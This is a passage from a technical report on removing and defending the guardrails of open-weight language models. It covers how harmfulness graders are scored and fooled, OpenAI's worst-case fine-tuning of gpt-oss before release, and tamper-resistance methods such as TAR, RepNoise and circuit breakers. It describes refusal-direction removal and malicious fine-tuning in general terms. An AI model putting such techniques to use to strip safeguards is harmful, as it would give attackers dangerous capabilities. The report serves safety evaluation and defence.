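| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

Larger models were not visibly better protected. There were only three comparisons, and the best open-weight models of 2026 are much larger, but Shi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from a model with about 320 billion weights, which also suggests that size does not protect a model.

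### Turning an answer into a number

TamperBench's harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a grading method. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it to measure how much useful information an answer gives. A judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, decides whether the answer is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

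score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with no specific or convincing content. An answer rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

The total score doesn't show whether refusals or poor answers lowered it, so the refusal rate and answer ratings are also needed to interpret it. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of requests, and its average ratings of 4.82 and 4.75 rescale to about 0.95. Multiplying 0.9, the share of requests it answered, by 0.95 gives its score of roughly 0.85. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76, lower than the larger Qwen3-8B-Base at 0.84, because its answers were worse. The two models refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time, so the smaller model's lower score doesn't show that its guardrail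 was more durable.

A similar check helps explain a difference between two model families. Post-trained Qwen3 models were usually less harmful after tampering than the versions with only pre-training. The reverse was true for Llama 3, apparently because post-training had taught the models to write better answers and they kept this skill after the attack.

With 313 requests, an average score has a margin of error of at most 0.046 at 90% confidence, according to Souly and colleagues. A gap of 0.02 between two models is therefore weak evidence that one guardrail is better than the other.

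### How well graders agree with people

Early studies often searched answers for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. Souly and colleagues compared this method and several others with human ratings of 1,361 answers, taking the median of five people's ratings for each answer. Bias is the average amount by which a grader's score exceeds the human score. The last column shows how well each grader's ranking of attack methods matches the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

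| Grader | Bias | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge: rates harm from 1 to 5 | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench: a model trained to classify answers | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, trained judge | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, general model with written criteria | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

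Scoring responses by searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by almost half the scale and tended to rank weaker attacks above stronger ones. This method counts a nonsensical response as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

The two StrongREJECT judges agree with human ratings about equally well, but their scores are not interchangeable. For five models that TamperBench graded with both, the trained judge's average scores were 0.09 to 0.14 lower than the general judge's. Switching from the general judge to the trained one could therefore make a defence appear to reduce harmfulness by about a tenth of the scale.

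More recent comparisons also favour structured grading. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on two human-labelled sets of answers. StrongREJECT agreed with the labels on 89.5% of answers in one set and 93.0% in the other. JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and grades them separately, did best, with 92.3% and 95.2%. Five of the six graders need a general language model, and Mu gave them all the same one without guardrails, because an ordinary model might refuse to grade harmful text.

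Percentages like these can make a grader look better than it is. People labelled 73 of the 330 answers in the second set as successful attacks, so a grader that called every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. The simpler grader from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, was right 85.5% of the time, but when it flagged an answer as a successful attack, people agreed only 64.7% of the time.

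### When judges raise false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its 6,642 answers came from prompt attacks on four open-weight models, and the trained StrongREJECT judge had flagged them all as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the judge's flags were correct. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers.

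These findings are compatible with the high agreement in the other studies. The audit included only flagged answers, and one of its attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose 20 of 10,000 attempts really succeed. A judge that grades 99% of harmless answers correctly will still flag about 100 harmless answers, along with at most 20 harmful ones. The test was also unusually hard for the four other judges, because one judge had already misgraded half of the answers.

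A search over weight edits can exploit a judge in the same way. TamperBench's optimisation program selects for high judge scores, so it may favour settings that produce answers the judge wrongly flags as harmful over settings that produce more harmful answers. False alarms also build up when a tester tries many edited models and counts a request as answered if any of them answers it. The audit did not cover tampering, but judges probably do better on a model that complies with nearly everything, because real successes then far outnumber false alarms. Scores are least reliable when a guardrail blocks most attacks, since most of the few flagged answers may then be mistakes.

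Testers can estimate the error by having people label a random sample of the flagged answers. If an attack appears to succeed on 60% of requests and people confirm half of the sample, the corrected rate is 30%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after this correction. Adding more judges is a poor substitute for human labels, because judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

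Unflagged answers also need checking. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so a judge may work less well on the fine-tuned model than on the original.

### Compliance without competence

A model can stop refusing and still be of no use. The judges in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) recognised refusals well, but they overrated replies that promised a step-by-step guide and then gave none. Souly and colleagues found a related problem with prompt attacks: the ones that overcame refusals most often also tended to make models less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) turns this loss into a number:

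jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the guardrail − accuracy after the attack) ÷ accuracy without the guardrail

The attacked model's accuracy covers only the questions on which the attack got an answer. If a model without a guardrail gets 80% right and the attacked model gets 60% right, the tax is 25%.

The capability loss caused by jailbreaks has since shrunk. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured it for 28 prompt attacks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses were larger on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Testers of strong models can therefore no longer assume that an attack produces poor answers.

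Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can produce the opposite error, where a judge scores incompetent answers as harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. Models trained this way tended to reply to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies unsafe. The Qwen model's measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%. The researchers recommend always measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

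A harmfulness score also can't show whether a convincing answer is correct, which takes experts or tests with known answers.

### When another judge or set of requests changes the ranking

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, combined five sets of harmful requests with five grading methods and applied all 25 combinations to 13 open-weight models. They generated each answer once and gave it to all five graders. For one set of requests, the set's own grader marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four marked 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. That grader counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the one that marked 12% required specific harmful details.

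For 8 of the 13 models, changing the grader moved the score more than changing the requests did. The grader's effect on rankings depended on how far apart the models were. Two of the three models whose refusals had been removed were always among the four least safe, while a model fine-tuned for finance, in the middle of the ranking, moved by nine places. Almost any reasonable grader can therefore tell a model with its refusals removed from a well-protected one, but a comparison between two moderately good guardrails may depend on the grader.

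Even the wording of the judge's instructions can affect the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave the same judge 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from requests about copyright, where the rate moved by almost 40 points. It moved by only about 4 points for chemical and biological requests and for cybercrime. That is reassuring for tests of the most dangerous topics, but 4 points is still a large change relative to the average rate for chemical and biological requests, which was only 5.5%.

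The choice of requests can reverse a conclusion about whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a guardrail. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on school maths problems. The same judge rated the altered model clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on 500 requests from another collection, BeaverTails.

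### What a report must state

Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. As more developers publish such tests, readers will want to compare them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the studies did not measure the same thing. Readers can tell whether two tests are comparable only if both reports describe the whole procedure.

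| Part of the test | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with its harmfulness and ability before tampering |
| Threat | The attacker's access and resources, and the families of tampering tested |
| Search | Trials per attack, how the testers chose them, how many stayed within the utility limit, and the total computation |
| Utility limit | The ability tests, the number of questions, the permitted loss, and results at other limits |
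| Requests | The source and number of requests, with results by topic |
| Grading | The judge's name and version, its exact instructions, the scale, and the threshold for success |
| Human check | How many answers people labelled, what they counted as harmful, and how often they agreed with the judge |
| Result | The worst case, the average, the margins of error, and the cost of the winning run |

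A reported "10% loss" on an exam can be ambiguous. For a model that starts at 45%, it could mean a relative loss of 4.5 points or a loss of 10 percentage points. "Human agreement" can also be ambiguous, because it depends on the criteria used to judge answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was complying, even if its instructions would not work, whereas StrongREJECT gives little credit to vague or unconvincing answers.

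Testers should keep the winning attack's settings and training examples out of the public report, but they can publish the judge's instructions, the scores for each request and the results of the human check in full. They can give the attack settings to the developer and a second evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The public can then check how the testers got from the scores to their conclusion without being able to repeat the attack, and the second evaluator can confirm that the attack works.

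## Deciding whether the weights can be released

Researchers have removed the guardrails of almost every open-weight model they have seriously attacked, usually at little cost. A developer can therefore seldom rely on guardrails when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The decision depends on what the model could do for a malicious user without them, compared with the help that user can already get:

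added capability = the most an attacker can get from the new model − the most the attacker can get without it

A developer deciding whether to release the weights needs to know both how much an attack costs and how dangerous a model a well-funded attacker could build.

Suppose a fine-tuned version of the new model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge. The best existing open model scores 50% as published and 58% after fine-tuning. The new model adds 10 points of capability if the developer compares it with the existing model as published, but 2 points if both are fine-tuned. The developer will therefore overestimate the added risk if it puts too little work into fine-tuning existing models, and underestimate it if it puts too little into fine-tuning its own.

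A small difference from existing models doesn't make a release safe, because those models may already be dangerous. Developers therefore also compare the altered model with a fixed threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon.

### What refusals hide

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a test of the published model can mislead. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is how much this capability increases when the model's safeguards are removed.

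A direct test would need realistic harmful requests with correct answers, and publishing one could help attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore combined two indirect measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of harmful requests answered

For biology, the accuracy is the score on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues also used. The share of requests answered is based on 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons.

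The five Llama 3 models tested had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. Fine-tuning them on 51 harmful examples or removing a refusal direction raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the largest model's effective dangerous capability rises from 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04 to 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, a gap of 0.77. The smallest model's gap is only 0.50. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with size in the Llama family and in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only those versions would have seen almost no difference in risk between a very small model and a very large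 one.

The product probably understates how much more the larger models know, because a model can get 25% on the multiple-choice test by guessing. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1 gives the smallest model 0.40 and the largest 0.80. By that measure the largest model knows twice as much as the smallest, compared with about one and a half times as much by the raw percentages.

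For a release decision, the capability of the altered model matters more than the gap, which mainly shows how misleading an ordinary safety test would be. A wide gap does not necessarily mean a more dangerous model. A model with no guardrails would have a gap of zero. Llama-3.3-70B complied with more harmful requests than the others before anyone altered it, which narrowed its gap without making it safer.

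The estimate may also overstate the danger, because a model that does well on multiple-choice questions may do worse on real harmful requests. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while removing a refusal direction had little effect on quality. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, both with ordinary safety training, and lacked the hardware to remove a refusal direction from the largest Llama.

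### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, but an attacker with more money could also teach it new skills. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI argued that this left out what determined attackers would do after release.

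OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, tracks those two areas and AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not fine-tune for self-improvement because the model was far from the threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

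The imagined attacker has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is hundreds of times the $1,200 that Vonk reports for removing GLM-5.3's guardrails. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding chosen results. It first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. OpenAI then trained one version on biology and web browsing, and another on cybersecurity exercises.

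OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts, its closed model o3 with refusals removed, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
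| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below | 1 point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The published gpt-oss scored 0 on the first test because it refused every question. A developer who saw only that result would have concluded that the model offered no help, but the altered version did better than the experts.

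SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars could probably get a good part of them.

Fine-tuning did much less to improve cybersecurity skills. The altered model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. It was 3 percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Neither model could complete any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints. gpt-oss never refused these tasks, but it tended to manage time badly, misuse its tools and abandon promising approaches too early.

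OpenAI also considered an attacker who keeps trying. It estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public software for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably reveal the intruder.

OpenAI concluded from these results that gpt-oss was below High, because the altered model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. It also concluded that publishing the weights would add only a little to what attackers already had, because another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High, and the company published the weights.

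### How well the conclusion holds up

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data aimed at the model's weakest biology skill, built a new test of that skill, and reported failures caused by refusals separately from those caused by lack of ability.

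METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI limited recommendations to ones it could carry out in 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

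METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but not what they were or how it had chosen them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI's judgement that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High seems to have depended heavily on that one skill.

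The new test on unpublished procedures supports the judgement, since o3 fell short of the experts there too. But outsiders can't tell whether passing both tests would make a model count as High, or whether a model that failed both could still give a novice dangerous help.

A stronger attacker might also have made the model more dangerous than OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledges that its training dataset was fairly small and that its software for letting the model use tools was simple. It suggests an attacker could combine the model with others, or train it further on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR describes a case outside the study's scope, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result. Someone with few resources could then download a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI tested.

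Researchers do not yet agree on how to tell when a search for the worst case has gone far enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing open-weight models, but describes rigorously estimating their worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's result is best read as good evidence about what attackers could do with the methods of mid-2025, and weaker evidence about what later attackers could do with the same weights.

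### Comparing a model with a moving baseline

The baseline changed during OpenAI's study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Other developers then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology. This stronger baseline lowered the estimated added risk of releasing gpt-oss without any change to the model itself.

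OpenAI's comparison was uneven, but it mostly erred on the side of caution. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. It based its conclusion that another open model usually matched gpt-oss on the published gpt-oss without web browsing, which was the closest match to how the other models were tested.

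Comparisons of this kind become a problem when every developer relies on them. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points above the best one available, the final model is 15 points above the original baseline, yet each developer could say its own release made little difference. OpenAI warns about this and says developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small increases does not take open models past a dangerous threshold.

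The gap between open and closed models at the time was already small on some tests. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology know-how. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an open model could plausibly have reached the High level by mid-2026.

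Open models have since become much better at software work, which matters for cyberattacks. Amazon (2026) released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo solved 65% of the tasks, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Claude Opus 4.8, two closed models of the previous generation. The current Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85%. These scores do not measure hacking ability, but GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks, so OpenAI's 2025 cybersecurity results clearly do not reflect what today's open models can do.

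### Which developers report such tests

The gpt-oss study remains unusual. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned safety-related selection of training data. Only the gpt-oss report covered tampering tests, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken precautions they didn't report.

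Large developers often reported little even about ordinary safety tests. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from its Llama models, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief test of how often Qwen2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried removing the safeguards before testing.

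In November 2026 Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, endorsed such tests in a guide it wrote with Concordia AI for developers of the most capable open models. The guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), calls worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before release and says that auditors need full access to the weights. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release: security partners evaluated the model under controlled conditions, more users then got access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The description does not specify whether those evaluations included tampering.

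Mistral, a French developer, also let people use its model before publishing the weights. It opened a public preview of the trillion-weight Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and published the weights later that month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training before the release had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

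A preview like this can expose problems while the developer still controls the model, but because of the extra training, the public received a different model from the one previewed. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the model's training, tool use or form of release changes. By that standard, a tampering test on the October 6 version would not be enough to clear the weights Mistral published three weeks later.

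Developers of recent open models tell prospective customers plenty about performance. Mistral advertises Large 4 for coding and cybersecurity, and Amazon promotes Ergo's speed, low cost and ease of customisation. A business choosing between them should also ask what each developer learned by altering the final weights, because benchmark scores don't show how much the models would help an attacker.

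### Turning test results into a decision

Tse and colleagues suggest judging a release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable elsewhere, but a developer can't publish weights on the internet for one country only.

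Their guide sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk after possible tampering | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including in altered versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with added protections | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company can often keep a risky closed model in use by adding identity checks and filters. It can't impose these on downloaded weights, so Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open models.

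The guide recommends an overall judgement of the four factors rather than a formula. This could lead to the problem METR found with gpt-oss, where outsiders could see the test results but not the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. A developer can reduce that problem by publishing its thresholds before testing. Since new tests will sometimes require new thresholds, METR suggests regular public updates as a practical compromise.

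Tse and colleagues write that no one has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, although a United Nations scientific panel has called for shared thresholds for AI. They also cite advice from TC260, a Chinese national standards body, that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. Rules on prohibited uses may deter businesses, but they don't prevent someone from altering a downloaded model.

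A developer with a model in the yellow zone can choose an option between full secrecy and full release. It could give the weights to vetted researchers, let approved users download them, or offer the model through its own service while studying how people use it. The first two options depend on every recipient keeping the weights secure, since one leak would have the same effect as publication.

Casper and colleagues describe some more technical options, none of which is ready to replace a release decision for a leading model:

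- In a split deployment, users run part of the model and the developer keeps the other layers on its servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and sending data back and forth slows the model down.
- Hardware locking lets a model run only on approved secure chips, which many users do not have.
- Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Mistral Large 4 has a trillion.

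### The case for releasing and the case for waiting

One of the best arguments for open release is that it helps defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can adapt an open model, run it on their own computers and use it to find weaknesses without sending confidential code to another company. They also depend less on a few suppliers. Mistral markets its model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

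Open weights also make independent safety research possible. Che, Young and Dombrowski, among others, could run their tampering experiments without a developer's permission because the weights were public. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. If developers published only weak models, researchers would have to guess whether their findings applied to strong ones.

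Supporters of open release can add that open-weight models have not led to widespread catastrophic misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges this but warns against taking it as evidence of safety. Earlier models were less capable, so their record is weak evidence about models that can carry out complete cyberattacks. Developers also can't see how people use downloaded models, so some misuse may go unnoticed. Serious harm has already occurred outside text models. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

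Open models can also make closed ones easier to attack. Bengio and colleagues explain that attackers can study an open model to find flaws that similar closed models share. Those flaws are harder to find by testing a closed model directly, because its provider can monitor and restrict the attempts. Judging a release only by the model's capability may therefore underestimate the risk.

The main reason to wait is that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one. Delaying a safe model by three months deprives users of its benefits for that time, while publishing a dangerous model three months too early gives it to attackers permanently. Waiting is most valuable when the developer expects to learn something important, for example from an unfinished tampering test, or when defenders can use the time to fix vulnerable systems. A delay that serves neither purpose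 only postpones the benefits and the harm.

The decision is hardest when a model is dangerous after tampering but no more capable than one already available. Withholding its weights would deprive legitimate users of its benefits and barely hinder attackers. However, two models with equal test scores are not necessarily equally useful to an attacker. OpenAI notes that they may differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, and in how often they hallucinate. A model that costs a tenth as much to run could let a criminal attack ten times as many targets on the same budget.

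A developer who wants to publish such a model should therefore show that it gives attackers no real advantage, by altering both models with the same effort and comparing their abilities and running costs. If the new model is clearly more useful to an attacker and its altered version crosses the danger threshold, the existence of other dangerous models is a poor reason to release it.

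## Training guardrails to resist weight edits

If changing a model's weights could make it dangerous, its developer can keep the weights private or try to make such changes harder. Ordinary refusal training shapes only how the model behaves with its current weights. Since Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2022, researchers have designed several kinds of training that also account for the ways an attacker could change those weights.

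### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR in two stages. They first gave the model a guardrail that did not need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, they trained the model to turn its activations on hazardous text towards random directions. They then adjusted the weights to minimise

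total loss = a × L_TR(attacked weights) + b × L_retain(released weights)

The attacked weights are what a fine-tuning attack would produce from the current ones. L_TR is averaged over several kinds of attack and is low if the attacked model is still safe. L_retain, which preserves ordinary ability, is the usual next-token loss on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. a and b set how much L_TR and L_retain count.

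One update has an inner loop, which simulates the attacker, and an outer loop, which changes the model that the developer will release:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 gradient steps.
2. Measure L_TR on the attacked copy and calculate its gradient there.
3. Calculate the gradient of L_retain at the original weights.
4. Discard the copy and use both gradients to move the original weights.

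Suppose a model has a single weight of 1.00 and the simulated attack moves it to 1.30. At 1.30, the rate of change of L_TR is 2. At 1.00, the rate of change of L_retain is −1. If a is 4, b is 1 and the step size is 0.01,

new weight = 1.00 − 0.01 × (4 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) = 0.93

The next simulated attack starts from 0.93. An exact calculation would also include how changing the starting weight alters the course of the attack. That is impractical for a model with 8 billion weights, so Tamirisa and colleagues assume that shifting the starting weights shifts the attacked weights by the same amount.

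The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell quickly, so an attacker who continued for slightly longer would have succeeded. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximised the attacked model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens. The attacker's loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, L_TR is low when the attacked model favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

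The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of hazardous multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and guessing would get 25%. RMU is an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
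| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its ordinary refusal training.

The protection also depended on which attacks the developer had simulated. In an earlier version of TAR, an attack that trained on harmless text before hazardous text raised biology accuracy to 58.7%. Once the researchers added a short version of this attack to the inner loop, accuracy after the full-length attack was only 29.7%. Developers can patch a weakness this way, but only if they think of the attack first. TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods. In attacks longer than 500 steps, the outcome varied with the order of the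 training examples.

### RepNoise and circuit breakers: disrupting the activations

Fine-tuning restores harmful answers quickly because the model's activations still carry the information those answers need. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove that information with a method called RepNoise, which minimises

total loss = loss on harmless text + a × distance between harmful activations and noise − b × loss on harmful text

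The first term preserves ordinary ability, and the last makes harmful answers less likely. Training with only these two terms mostly changed the final layers and left the information in earlier layers intact. The middle term compares each layer's activations for harmful text with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If the activations followed that random pattern regardless of the text, they would contain no information that later layers could use to distinguish one harmful request from another or produce an answer.

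Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With the RepNoise defense, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, but without the noise term it reached between 0.26 and 0.77. RepNoise gave no protection when the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed during defensive training, which supports their view that the change has to reach deep into the model.

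A high score here does not always mean that the model gives useful help. A model that started from random weights scored up to 0.86 after the same attacks by imitating harmful text. The low scores for RepNoise are more informative because the attacked model failed even to imitate such text.

RepNoise also resisted attacks on five categories of harm that the researchers had left out of the defensive training. But these categories came from the same dataset as the training examples, and the defence failed when the attack used a different set of harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues also report that larger gradient steps and more data can defeat it.

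Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, disrupted the activations for a different purpose, which was to stop prompts from drawing out harmful answers. Their main method is representation rerouting, one of the eight methods that Che and colleagues later attacked. It compares the model in training with a fixed copy of the original and minimises

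total loss = c × max(0, similarity of new and original activations on harmful text) + d × distance between new and original activations on harmless text

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4) and training changes it to (4, −3), then 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the similarity and this part of the loss are both 0. Later layers then receive an activation unrelated to the one they need to continue the answer. During training, c falls by half while d rises from zero, so the developer first disrupts the harmful activations and then gives more weight to preserving the harmless ones.

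Rerouting cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. An attack that tampered with the activations along directions linked to refusal succeeded 91.2% of the time on the original model and 8.7% of the time on the rerouted one.

Zou and colleagues tested attacks on prompts and activations, but fine-tuning gave a very different result. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a rerouted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, more often than on the fine-tuned model that never had circuit breakers. This fits Che and colleagues' results for rerouting.

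### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accepted that an attacker will be able to train the model and tried to make the result useless. Their method, SEAM, relies on how a gradient step for one task affects another. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_ord the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. When an attacker takes a small step to lower the harmful loss,

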